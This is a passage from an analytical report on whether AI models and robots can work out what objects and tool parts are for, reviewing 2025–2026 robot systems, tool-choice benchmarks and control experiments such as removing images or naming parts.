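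*Update.* After each simulated or real attempt, the model becomes more likely to consider placements similar to those that worked well. It still samples some placements from the original rule, in case it has been focusing on the wrong part of the scene.

The model needed 4.24 attempts per level on average, and people needed 4.48. Across levels, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.71. Allen and colleagues then tested the model, without adjusting it, and 50 other people on ten new levels. Some of these levels required new strategies, such as balancing or breaking things. The correlations were higher, at 0.85 for the number of attempts and 0.95 for the success rate. This makes it less likely that the model fitted the first results only because the researchers had tuned it to them.

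Removing the starting rule, simulation or updating significantly worsened the model's fit to people's performance in the main experiment. Without the starting rule, the model searched in the wrong places. Without simulation, it tried hopeless placements, and without updating, it did not move towards promising ones. On the new levels, removing the starting rule or simulation still worsened the fit, but removing updating made no reliable difference.

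Two other versions tested different explanations. One learned more about the objects' physical properties as it played, but it matched people no better than the version that did not, so players probably did not need to learn new physics during the game. The other replaced the starting rule and the simulation with a neural network that had practised on 4,500 randomly generated levels, and it barely did better than random guessing. This is evidence against only one learning method, from 2015, and other networks might learn a good strategy from practice.

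People and the model had difficulty with different problems. In one level, a ball sits in a container, and the easiest solution is to put a tool underneath and tip the container over. The model found this quickly, but many people tried to knock the container over from above. In another example, one tool fits exactly into a hole. Many people noticed this at once, but the model succeeded only 10 percent of the time because it had no way to assess how a tool might fit without simulating it. People seem to have richer expectations about what is worth trying, but these expectations sometimes mislead them.

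The researchers gave the model nearly correct physics, so it did not have to learn any. Its close match with people supports the idea that people use rough simulations, but the experiment does not show how people gain the ability to simulate.

### Robot tool use in 2026

In the Virtual Tools model, the researchers wrote the rule for what to consider. Several robot systems from 2026 use a multimodal model instead, since it can draw on what people have written about a wide range of objects.

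Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, describe ToolAnalogy, a system that starts with a robot that can already do a task with one tool, such as pulling a puck closer with a toy hockey stick. GPT-5.2 looks at the stick and suggests features that might matter, such as its length, its weight and the angle of its blade. Another program makes altered copies of the stick, changing one feature at a time, and the robot tries them in simulation. In these trials, the shaft's length and the blade's angle mattered for pulling, but the blade's thickness made little difference.

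This is much like changing a decisive or an irrelevant feature of Ana's tool, except that the robot does it to find out which features are decisive. It also finds the range of values that works for each feature. When the system sees a new object, it reshapes its model of the stick to match the object, then checks whether the decisive features are within those ranges.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the system ten times on each of three tasks. A robot arm pulled a puck with objects such as a selfie stick or a walking cane, and scooped up sweets with objects such as a cup or a toy shoe. A four-legged robot climbed onto crates and boxes to reach a shelf. All three tasks involve new uses for familiar objects, which is the second step of the scale. Each method ranked the objects, and its score was the percentage of suitable objects among its top n choices, where n was the total number of suitable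 objects.

| Task | ToolAnalogy | GPT-5.2, given a picture | Best method based on looks or learned affordances | Simulation with detailed models of every object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling | 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Scooping | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Reaching | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |

The pattern of scores suggests that each task had only two or three suitable objects, so a single different choice could change a score considerably. The comparison with GPT-5.2 also needs care because methods that relied on pictures often ranked crowbars highly for pulling, but the crowbars were too heavy for the robot arm. An adult could pull a puck with a crowbar, so some of these answers may have been right for a person but wrong for the robot.

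ToolAnalogy's mistakes came from several sources. GPT-5.2 failed to suggest about 4 percent of the important features, and the program that altered the tools could not make about 14 percent of the suggested changes. Two of 24 objects, including the toy shoe, which bends, behaved differently in reality than in simulation.

*GROW2* (Deng, Liu and Hsu, 2026) relies more heavily on the multimodal model and does not test a tool in simulation before using it. GPT-5.2 lists the objects on a table and their parts, then chooses a tool, the part to hold and the part to use. For example, it might choose the edge of a plate to cut a cake if there is no knife. Other programs locate the chosen parts in three dimensions, and a planner moves the robot's arm.

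Deng and colleagues tested GROW2 on 100 computer-generated scenes, 20 each for pounding, cutting, lifting, sweeping and pouring. It succeeded in 86.7 percent of them, while other methods succeeded in 21 to 47 percent. For two of those methods, the tool was specified in advance, but they still succeeded in only 42 and 47 percent of scenes, which shows how much success depends on finding the right part of the tool. When the researchers removed the step that reconstructs hidden parts of an object, GROW2's success rate fell to 62.7 percent. The system did about as well in 50 trials with a real robot, and choosing the wrong tool or part was the most common cause of failure.

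These objects were also familiar, though often used in new ways. GPT-5.2 could have chosen the plate by associating thin edges with cutting. The researchers had specified how to perform each of the five actions, including how to line up an edge with the item to be cut, so GPT-5.2 did not have to predict what the plate would do to the cake.

*A2-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a multimodal model with a simulator and a vision-language-action model, which is a multimodal model trained to output robot movements. The system treats a tool's affordance as a hypothesis to test. People first control the robot remotely to show it a task with 5 to 12 different tools. GPT-6 Astra then rebuilds the scenes in the simulator and tries to work out which part of each tool performs the task and how that part has to move.

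In one task, the robot had to lift a keyring from one peg and move it to another. With one new tool, the part that GPT-6 Astra first chose missed the ring in simulation. In a later attempt, the tool caught the ring, but the tool's angle let the ring slide off. After another change, the ring stayed on. The system saves successful methods and reuses them for other tools. It describes the working part of a tool with 12 numbers that give its position and directions, which the vision-language-action model uses to control the robot.

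One of the other two tasks was to cut through sand and put the cut portion in a bowl, and the other was to move a plate to a higher level of a rack. Each task had five or ten tools that had not appeared in the demonstrations. The table shows average success rates across the three tasks with a real robot. Each rate comes from 150 trials, except the rate for GPT-6 Astra's direct control, which comes from 60.

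| Method | Tools from the demonstrations | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, the vision-language-action model on its own | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| A2-VLA without revisions in simulation | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| Full A2-VLA | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| The same kind of policy, with affordances supplied by people | 54.0% | 47.3% |

With new tools, the full system succeeded in 53 of 150 trials and π0.5 succeeded in seven, which is the gain of 30.7 percentage points that Zhou and colleagues report. Much of the gain came from testing in simulation. Without that testing, the system succeeded only 33 times. Studying several tools also helped. When the system had studied only one tool for the keyring task, its success rate in simulation ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the new tool. After it had studied five, the rate ranged from 79 to 86 percent.

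People had shown the robot the task, so it did not have to work out what any tool was for. The tools were new to π0.5, but GPT-6 Astra had probably encountered many hooks and edges in its training data. The results therefore concern new tools for a known job, which is the first or second step of the scale. They provide little evidence about objects whose purpose is unknown.

### What physical success adds

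A system can say that a hook is for lifting because the two words often appear together, but a robot has to use the actual hook to lift a keyring, and the result shows whether it was right. Physical tests also avoid disputes about what the maker intended, and they make it clear that the affordances being tested are the robot's, since it has to use its own gripper.

Failure is harder to interpret. Goldenberg and Hagmann's patients with right-sided brain damage could choose the correct novel tool but had trouble using it, and robots have similar difficulties. Even when people supplied the affordances in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the robot failed in more than half of its trials with new tools. The full system succeeded in 86 percent of simulated trials, in which a planner moved the tool, but in only 35 percent of real ones. Counting only real successes would underestimate how often the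 system had identified a suitable part of the tool.

Success doesn't show that the vision-language-action model understands why a tool works, either. In simulation, A2-VLA adapts a demonstration by moving the new tool so that its working part follows nearly the same path as the old tool's did. If the two parts have similar shapes, this will often succeed because of that similarity alone. The 12 numbers that describe a tool don't include its material, so a steel hook and a soft rubber hook of the same shape would have the same description, even though the rubber one might bend and drop the ring.

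The simulator could predict that difference if it had the right information about the rubber, so the system as a whole has a world model in this report's sense, at least for objects and movements the simulator can represent. The system succeeded less often without the revisions in simulation, which is direct evidence that the simulator's predictions were useful. But engineers wrote the simulator's physics. When GPT-6 Astra had to identify the working parts of new tools without the rest of the system, the resulting movements succeeded in 38 percent of simulated trials. The model may have predicted what the tools would do, or it may have recognised parts that usually do such jobs.

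## Tests of language and multimodal models

Even when GPT-6 Astra identified the working part of a new tool, the robot could still fail to use the tool for unrelated reasons. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model about objects in words or with a picture and scoring its answers, but the answers are then not tested physically. A model whose training data include a lot about saucepans may be repeating what people have written about them. In most of these tests, the model has to choose which object would do a job, and nearly all the tests use objects that people have written about at length.

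### Substitute tools in words

Glenberg and Robertson (2000) asked people to judge sentences in which a man dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. According to Gjerde and colleagues, people were sensitive to whether the object would work, but Latent Semantic Analysis, a program that derives the meanings of words from the texts they occur in, was not. Jones and colleagues (2022) tried the same task with three language models. GPT-3 treated drying one's feet with glasses as less likely than drying them with a shirt, though it was less sensitive to the difference than people were. Two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, were not sensitive to it. A shirt used as a towel, like the substitute tools in later text tests, is a known object in a new use, which is the second step of the novelty scale.

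Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked people and models to choose a tool when the usual one was missing. One problem was to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, using a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee, but the pot would protect your hand. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85.2 percent of the time, and the 30 adults did so 95.7 percent of the time.

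Yiu and colleagues also asked which object goes best with the missing sleeve, and the right answer is the lid. Language models did almost as well as people on this question, but they often chose the lid for the practical problem too. Gjerde and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 75.9 percent on the practical problems and GPT-3.5 scored 58.9 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

Yiu and colleagues compare these models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. They argue that finding a new use for an object requires an understanding of causes that comes from contact with the world. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the adults outscored the children by 10.5 percentage points, while the children outscored GPT-4 by 9.3. They add that nobody took the larger gap to mean that children struggle with tool innovation. In their view, GPT-4's score is a sign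 of rapid progress since GPT-3.

Their own twenty questions, which they wrote from scratch to keep them out of the models' training data, have four options instead of three. In one, you have to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mittens. You have a balloon, a chef's hat, a saucepan lid and a beach towel. Which would you use?

The correct answer is the towel, because thick cloth slows the transfer of heat to the hand. The hat and the lid were included because people associate them with kitchens. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, chose the towel only 7 percent of the time, while its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, always chose it. One of Claude 3 Sonnet's explanations was that a lid would insulate the hand because lids withstand high temperatures. But withstanding heat doesn't make a metal lid an insulator, since metal conducts heat.

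In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored about 12 points below the 100 British adults when told to name only the chosen object. When told to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85 percent, less than one point below the adults. GPT-3.5 remained far behind with either instruction. Yiu and colleagues had not asked for step-by-step assessments, so part of the gap they found may have been due to their prompts.

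A second experiment, with 296 people, added a version with nine options and one that showed the four options as pictures. Each person took only one version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each option | 86.0 | (not tested) | 83.0 |
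| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each option | 81.0 | (not tested) | 59.7 |

People and both of these models scored 9 or 10 points lower when they had five more wrong answers to choose from. If the models had relied much more than people on which objects usually go with which tasks, the extra objects associated with the task should have lowered their scores more than people's.

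Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 points lower when it was given pictures of the objects instead of their names. It could answer most of the same questions in words, so its difficulty was presumably with the pictures rather than with what the objects could do. GPT-4o did not have this difficulty, but that does not show that it inferred the objects' functions from their appearance, because it could have named each object and then solved the problem in words.

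One question was how to carry water without a glass, and the right answer was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 got this right only 10 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was always right. GPT-3.5's explanations included the fact that a cap keeps water out, but not the inference that an upturned cap would keep water in. Another question was how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife. People chose a ruler 80 percent of the time, while both GPT models did very badly and tended to choose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such things, it may be hard to learn that a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut a cucumber. However, a peeler has a blade, so the models' answer is not absurd.

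GPT-4o's results show that a model can do this task about as well as people without handling any objects. They don't settle the argument about contact with the world, though, because the people who wrote GPT-4o's training data had handled saucepans and towels, so the model may have combined facts that others discovered. New questions about familiar objects cannot rule this out, even if researchers keep the questions out of the training data.

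### Choosing tools from a picture

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can choose the right tools from pictures. An unrelated benchmark for the same skill has a name that differs only by a hyphen. *PhysToolBench* uses just over 1,000 pictures of numbered objects, each with a task. The model has to give the number of the right tool or tools, or answer "None" if nothing in the picture would work. GPT-5 did best of 32 models, with 62.2 percent, while five people scored between 87.9 and 93.2 percent.

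Scores differ widely between kinds of question, which the overall score does not show. The last column of the table gives the results of the people with the lowest and highest overall scores.

| What the question requires | Example | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the usual tool | A kitchen knife for vegetables | 90.2% | 91.7 and 96.2% |
| Choosing a tool with a certain property | A cast-iron pan for very high heat | 63.8% | 87.8 and 93.6% |
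| Combining tools | Batteries and a remote control | 50.4% | 85.1 and 90.8% |
| Noticing that a tool doesn't work | A cracked plunger | 36.8% | 90.4 and 94.0% |
| Improvising | A coin for a slotted screw | 46.0% | 81.7 and 89.1% |

GPT-5 was close to human performance when it only had to recognise the usual tool. It did worst with broken tools, such as a corkscrew with a snapped screw, because their names suggest the wrong answer. The broken tools are new examples of known kinds, the first step of the novelty scale. The coin belongs at the second step, but it is an easy test of improvisation because many people have written about using coins on screws.

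Zhang and colleagues conclude from the results on broken tools that the models have only shallow associations between tools and jobs. But a crack can be small, so the models may not have seen it. To investigate, the researchers used another program to find and cut out each object so the model could examine it separately. GPT-5's score on the broken tools then rose from 36.8 to 54.8 percent, and GPT-4o's from 35.5 to 45.8 percent.

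This suggests that a good part of the problem was seeing the damage. However, Prismatic-7B, a small model, scored 56.0 percent on these questions, higher than GPT-5 even with the close-ups, because it answered "None" to almost everything. The close-ups may have made GPT-5 better at seeing damage, or just more willing to reject tools. The researchers tried them only on the broken-tool questions, and repeating the procedure with undamaged tools would show which explanation is right.

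Other mistakes are harder to attribute to poor visual perception. In one example, none of the leading models chose a flat-head screwdriver of the right size for a cross-head screw. Many models also had difficulty telling an HDMI cable from a DisplayPort cable, but in this case it is unclear whether the errors came from misperceiving the plug's shape or from a lack of knowledge about what the shape meant.

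Prismatic-7B is one of four models in the test that serve as the starting point, or backbone, for vision-language-action models. The four scored between 4.6 and 15.9 percent overall. PaliGemma-3B scored lowest. It is the backbone of π0, an earlier version of the π0.5 model that did badly with new tools in Zhou and colleagues' robot experiment. These backbones are small, and other small models also did badly, so the low scores are probably due more to size than to the backbones' use in robotics.

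Training models further for robotics doesn't seem to help much either. The largest RoboBrain-2 model, which had such training, scored 40.5 percent, and the middle one scored 34.9 percent. The general-purpose Qwen models they were built from scored 40.8 and 40.7 percent. If a robot has to deal with unusual tools, it therefore makes sense to let a larger model choose how to use them, as A2-VLA does.

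### Specialist tools

*Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the other benchmark, PhysTool-Bench, which is considerably harder. It contains 2,510 tasks and 2,678 different tools from fields such as manufacturing, electrical work, farming and healthcare. On average, a picture shows 8.6 tools and the task requires 3.1 of them. The model first lists all the tools it can see. It then receives the task and must choose exactly the right tools and put them in a workable order.

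Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 21.0 percent of the tasks, and the next best model, GPT-5.2, completed 10.7 percent. Gemini's score rises to 32.1 percent when unnecessary tools are allowed. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of tools a task needs. Gemini completed 34.5 percent of tasks that needed two tools but only 0.5 percent of those that needed six or more. It chose a correct first tool about 56 percent of the time, regardless of how many tools the task needed. This is probably a better measure of how well it understands individual tools than its completion rate.

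For comparison, a member of the research team attempted 100 of the tasks and completed 38 percent. This person completed 75 percent of the tasks in fields they reported knowing very well, and therefore less than 38 percent of the rest. One person's results are imprecise, but they suggest that the test rewards knowledge of a trade at least as much as the ability to work out what an unknown tool could do.

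For most people, some of these tools are rare kinds, the third step of the scale. Few people could tell an arbor press from a hydraulic press or a punch press. But the models' training data probably includes manuals and catalogues for all three, so the tools may be more familiar to the models than to the annotator. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because Gemini models helped write the tasks and check the answers.

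Ma and colleagues argue that the models' main weakness is knowledge of what tools are for rather than sight. They examined 100 of Gemini's failures to find out why it had left out tools that it needed:

- 41.3 percent of the missing tools were ones it had listed at first but did not include in its plan;
- 36.7 percent were clearly visible, but it never listed them;
- 22 percent were hidden or too small to recognise.

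Only the first group is clear evidence of a functional failure. The other two make up more than half of the missing tools, and in both, Gemini had not identified the tool. Ma and colleagues also report that an object detector found 70.5 percent of the tools in the pictures, compared with about 57 percent for Gemini. The pictures therefore contained enough visual evidence to find more of the tools, though the detector had an easier job because it was given a list of their names. Gemini seems to have had substantial problems with both identifying tools and recognizing their function.

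The pictures came from an image generator, but this doesn't seem to have made the test harder. The success rate was 19.4 percent on 201 tasks with real photographs and 19.9 percent on generated pictures.

### The right object and the right part

Someone can choose the right object without understanding how it would help. A person who chooses a key to open a taped box may be thinking of its serrated edge, which would cut the tape, or may only associate keys with opening things. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a text-only benchmark of 14,000 problems, therefore requires models to identify the useful part as well as the object. The problems are based on a catalogue of about 4,000 objects with their parts, properties and possible uses. Ten language models often chose a plausible object, but their scores fell by over 60 percent when they also had to identify the right part.

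The same group later added pictures. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-CreativityBench, a set of 333 problems. Each problem starts from a part of an object and a use that its properties allow. An AI-assisted process then produces a situation in which someone needs that use, without mentioning the part, and adds other objects. Some of these seem to offer the same use but lack a decisive property, such as a sharp enough edge. The model first receives a picture of the whole scene and can request closer pictures of individual objects and parts before it answers.

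Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of eight models without special training, chose the right object in 44.7 percent of the problems and both the right object and the right part in 24.0 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5 and 19.2 percent on the same two measures. All the problems involve everyday objects in unusual uses, which is the second step of the scale.

The models' requests for closer pictures give some evidence of where they went wrong. When Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong object, it had already looked closely at the right one 75 percent of the time, so failing to look at the object was usually not the problem. But when it failed to name the right object and part, it had looked closely at the right part only 11 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 looked closely at fewer than two objects and fewer than two parts on average before answering.

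It is unclear whether this is a failure of vision. The models could have seen the right part if they had asked, but knowing which part to examine requires some idea of what it might do. Results on the text-only benchmark support the view that the difficulty lies in reasoning about function, since models did much worse with parts than with objects even without pictures to misread.

Training can improve these scores. Qian and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on problems with different scenes and objects from those in the test. It first learned to imitate good searches, then to prefer well-supported answers to plausible mistakes. Its score rose from 15.6 to 41.7 percent, and its average number of steps fell from 19 to 6. The model may have become better at connecting properties with uses. But the training and test problems were made from the same catalogue by the same method, so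 it may also have learned what sort of answer counts as correct in that catalogue. The benchmark accepts only one combination of object and part, and because the pictures are generated, nobody can physically test whether another would have worked.

### Devices and their parts

Some questions about an object's function are hard to answer from any single picture. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SFI-Bench, a set of 1,555 multiple-choice questions about existing videos of rooms. A model might have to use brand, design or location to work out which remote control belongs to which television, and the two may never appear in the same frame. GPT-5.4 did best on these questions, scoring 76.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

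Other questions in SFI-Bench ask how to operate a device or why it has stopped working. The answers come from manuals, and some models could search the web for them. The best scores were 77.7 percent for operation and 72.1 percent for faults. Web search improved GPT-5's score by up to 8 points, provided that the model also spent long enough reasoning. One would expect this gain if the casing of a modern device reveals little about how to use it. The devices are new examples of known kinds, so a model that recognises one already has most of what it needs to find the manual.

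Mechanical parts usually reveal more about what they do. *EngIntervene* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,229 questions about engineering drawings, diagrams and photographs, from car parts to pipework. The first group of questions asks what a component is, what it does or why a designer gave it a certain feature. The second asks how the parts work together, for example how motion passes from one to another. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on both, with 73.0 percent on the first and 57.6 percent on the second.

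These two figures aren't directly comparable because the first group of questions is multiple-choice, while answers to the second earn partial credit for each correct element. A training experiment gives better evidence that knowing what a part is for differs from knowing how it works. After the researchers trained three small models on material from the benchmark, all three improved by 3 to 5 points on the first group but got worse on the second, where Qwen3.5-4B fell from 29.2 to 14.2 percent. The models may have learned to associate parts with functions without learning anything about mechanisms, or they may have picked up a style of answer that left out details the marking scheme required.

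The hardest questions in *EngIntervene* describe a change to a design and ask, for example, whether it would solve a problem without causing another, or which of several changes would be best. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 67.8 percent of the available credit but gave a completely satisfactory answer only 30.8 percent of the time. In one analysis, about a third of its answers that met every requirement about the goal of the change failed to explain fully why the change would work.

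Many of these components are rare kinds to a person without engineering training, but they may not be rare to a model. The researchers adapted 2,850 of the questions from existing ones, mostly from published examinations with answer keys, and the models did better than chance on the multiple-choice questions even without the pictures.

### Everyday scenes

Engineering drawings test knowledge that most people don't have. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead kept only questions that any attentive adult should be able to answer, and rejected those that a close-up of the right spot would settle. Its 522 questions are about ordinary photographs and videos, and models answer in their own words. Twenty people scored 93.1 percent, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent.

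Two of the benchmark's eleven categories are relevant to function inference. One has 41 questions about affordances and whether things fit together, and the other has 33 about the mechanism behind an event. These are the scores of three leading models at their highest reasoning settings, with one attempt per question.

| Model | Affordance and fit | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 61% |
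| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 39% |

With so few questions, each score could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Claude Opus 5.5's affordance score fell from 54 to 41 percent and then rose to 56 percent as its reasoning setting increased, which is probably mostly chance. But the gap between models and people is too large to be chance, since people scored about 95 percent or more in the broader groups that contain these two categories.

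The affordance questions are less about tools than the name suggests. One is whether two more books would fit on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because there was too little space beside one of the books. The correct answer was yes, because you could straighten the leaning books and push them together. Another is only whether certain actors on a stage are touching. Nearly everything in the scenes is a new example of a known kind, which is the first step of the scale.

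A question about mechanism is closer to the subject. GPT-6 Sol, a weaker relative of Astra, was shown a picture of a small wheeled robot lying upside down and asked what would have to happen for it to move by itself. It answered that the robot would need power and a program to turn its wheels. This is true of wheeled robots in general, and a system could say it without looking at the picture. The answer left out that someone would first have to turn this robot over, because its wheels are in the air.

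GPT-6 Sol may have failed to see that the robot was upside down, or it may have seen this and not realised that it mattered. Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish between such causes by having another model, Claude Opus 5, sort 8,573 wrong answers. For affordance and fit, Claude attributed 62 percent of the failures to misjudging size or space and another 22 percent to mistaking an overlap in the picture for real contact or alignment. For mechanism, the most common cause, at 47 percent, was missing a decisive detail. Faulty logic was rarely the main cause in either category.

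This would make sight the main problem, but Claude Opus 5 had only the written question, the correct answer and the model's answer. From these alone, it would be hard to tell whether a model had missed a detail or seen it and ignored it, as the upside-down robot shows.

In a more direct test, the researchers put four models into software that let them inspect the media repeatedly, for instance by zooming in. Across the four, scores rose from 43.6 to 55.0 percent on affordance and fit, and from 47.6 to 56.0 percent on mechanism. Closer inspection must therefore have corrected some mistakes, although the models also reasoned for longer. But on the 387 questions in this comparison, which came from all eleven categories, the models mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space almost as often with the software (101 times) as without it (102 times).

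Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth. A robot that can look from several sides, like the one that scanned containers from 24 positions, would have that information. But people did well with the same flat pictures, so the missing depth cannot be the whole explanation.

Such scores also go out of date quickly. Two models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 30.0 and 46.6 percent on the whole benchmark. The 62.2 percent on PhysToolBench came from a version of GPT-5 released in August 2025, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

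### An invented machine

None of the picture tests uses a kind of object invented for the test, so none reaches the fourth step of the novelty scale. Yiu and colleagues do describe an experiment with an invented object, a virtual machine called a blicket detector. It lights up and plays music when the right blocks, called "blickets", are on it. Some versions need only one blicket, while others need a combination of blocks.

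Four-year-olds worked out how a blicket detector behaved by trying blocks on it. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including versions of GPT and LaMDA, and asked them which blocks were blickets. The models struggled to find the rule, which the children had found after only a handful of observations. These were early models, from 2023 or before. The machine was also not entirely new to them, since psychologists had been publishing experiments with blicket detectors for about two decades.

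The children learned from what happened when they acted, as Stoytchev's robot did with its hockey puck, so the experiment also tests something other than function inference. A blicket looks like any other block, so nobody could have told by looking which blocks would make the machine play.

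## Experiments that change the object or hide it

A test score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, just as Ana's correct guess didn't show how she identified the nutcracker. A model that picks the corkscrew from a photograph of kitchen tools may simply have recognised it, and if the question lists the options in words, the model may have been able to answer without the photograph.

Controlled changes to the input can show what a model's answer depends on. If researchers remove the picture and the model still answers correctly, its answer did not depend on the picture. If they snap the screw off a corkscrew and the model still recommends the tool, it either failed to detect the break or did not use that information in its answer.

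### Taking the picture away

In a no-image control, researchers ask the same questions with the pictures removed. Models often still answer many of them correctly. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of academic problems with pictures, without seeing the pictures. *MMGist* (2026) reports no-image scores of 51.2 percent on MMMU and 66.7 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

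Brown and colleagues describe two shortcuts that make this possible. One is general knowledge. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a picture without looking, because most refrigerators are about the same height. The other is a pattern in the test. In one benchmark, books appear in 64 questions about which of two objects is closer, and they are the closer object in 60.

An ordinary no-image control can miss such patterns, because a model has to learn them before it can use them. To find them, Brown and colleagues trained a small language model on the text and answers of four-fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every question had been used for testing. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 percent without any video. A test of broken tools could have the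 same weakness if "None" is usually the right answer.

A control that removes the image can also underestimate what a model can do from the text if the prompt mentions that the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models, and four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy on average. Some of that was luck, since one of the benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions. But when the researchers told one of the models, GPT-5.1, that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell further in most categories.

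None of those benchmarks is about function. Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of everyday scenes, provides the best evidence that some related questions do need the picture. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent. In the group of questions that includes affordances, it scored 5.5 percent. It answered only four of the 522 questions correctly on all three attempts.

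The model had to answer in its own words, so it could not work by eliminating options. However, its instructions were to say so if it lacked information, and not to guess. Asadi and colleagues' result suggests that this lowered the score. Many of the correct answers were to questions with only two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor, and a model willing to guess would have got more of these right. The 6.6 percent is probably too low as an estimate of what GPT-6 Astra can do from the text, but the instructions are unlikely to explain all of a fall as large as 47 points.

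Even so, a model may need the picture only to recognise the object. It might identify a corkscrew, for example, and then remember what corkscrews are for instead of working out the function from the picture. To test for this, researchers have to change something more specific than whether there is a picture.

### Naming the part

In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) asked eight models what movement a robot should apply to each of 19 computer-drawn objects, including cameras, refrigerators and safes. The objects were new examples of known kinds, the first step of the novelty scale. The right answer was "pull" for ten objects, "push" for eight and "lift" for one, so a program that always answered "pull" would score 53 percent.

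None of the eight models did as well as the program. "Push" was the right answer in 64 cases, and they gave it only once. Their explanations showed that they missed it because they had a different action in mind. When asked about a camera, they described how to pick it up, but the answer scored as correct was to press its button. When Sattigeri named the part in the question, every model's accuracy rose by 32 to 63 percentage points, and all eight beat the program.

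Sattigeri concluded that the models knew what to do with each part and mainly had trouble choosing the right part. But naming the part can also give away the action, because anyone who reads the word "button" can answer "push" without looking at the camera.

To separate these explanations, *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on the same 19 objects under six conditions, which varied how much help the models received. Some conditions gave the part's location, as a point and a box around it, while others gave its name, or both. The last condition added the part's joint type and axis of movement.

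The table shows how many of the 19 answers were correct. Where there are two numbers, the second is for the same questions without the picture.

| Help given | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Object's name | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Object's name, part's location | 5 → 5 | 5 → 9 | 10 → 11 |
| Object's name, part's name | 14 → 11 | 13 → 12 | 13 → 17 |
| Object's name, part's name and location | 16 → 9 | 13 → 12 | 17 → 17 |
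| All of these and the part's mechanics | 13 → 11 | 10 → 10 | 15 → 17 |

When the models were given the part's location but not its name, they scored 26, 26 and 53 percent, no better than always answering "pull". When they were given the name but not the location, they scored 74, 68 and 68 percent. The low scores in the first two rows are less informative, because an object such as a washing machine has both a door and buttons, and the question did not specify which one the robot should use.

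Each part name, such as "hinge door" or "slider button", always goes with the same action in this set, so a model could find the answer by association alone. GPT-5's results fit this explanation well. Removing the picture did not lower its score in any of the three conditions that included the part's name, and raised it in two of them.

GPT-4o mini is an exception. When it had both the name and the location, it got 16 answers right with the picture and only nine without, which suggests that it was using the picture. But it also put almost all its answers in the wrong format, so they needed extra processing, and each model answered each question only once, so Sattigeri treats the cause of the drop as unknown. *GroundBench* concludes that association probably contributed substantially to the gains in the earlier study, but not that it explains all of them.

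The poor results with locations are harder to interpret. The models repeated the locations almost perfectly, but they could have done that by copying the numbers without finding the right spot in the picture. Also, 12 of the 19 boxes were only approximate. The models may have known what to do with a door or a button but not realised which one was inside the box.

Adding a description of the joint's mechanics lowered all three models' scores. In a second set of 28 hand tools, it lowered two models' scores and left the third unchanged. Sattigeri offers no explanation. The description should help a model that is working out how a part would move, or at least do no harm, so the lower scores are evidence against causal reasoning. The evidence is weak because the technical details may simply have been confusing.

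In another *GroundBench* test, Sattigeri kept the picture the same but asked about a different part of the object, one that needs a different action. For example, a question about a washing machine's door might become one about its button. The test included 74 such changes, involving 32 objects. GPT-5 gave the right action for the new part 86 percent of the time, GPT-5 mini 84 percent and GPT-4o mini 66 percent. The models rarely gave the action for the original part.

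These models were therefore not just recognising a washing machine and recalling what people usually do with one. They may still have been associating the new part's name with an action, and Sattigeri did not run this test without pictures. But when the right action changed from pushing to lifting, GPT-5 was wrong all nine times, and five of those times it still answered "push". It answered "lift" only twice in the study's 356 questions, however, so it may have been generally unlikely to give that answer.

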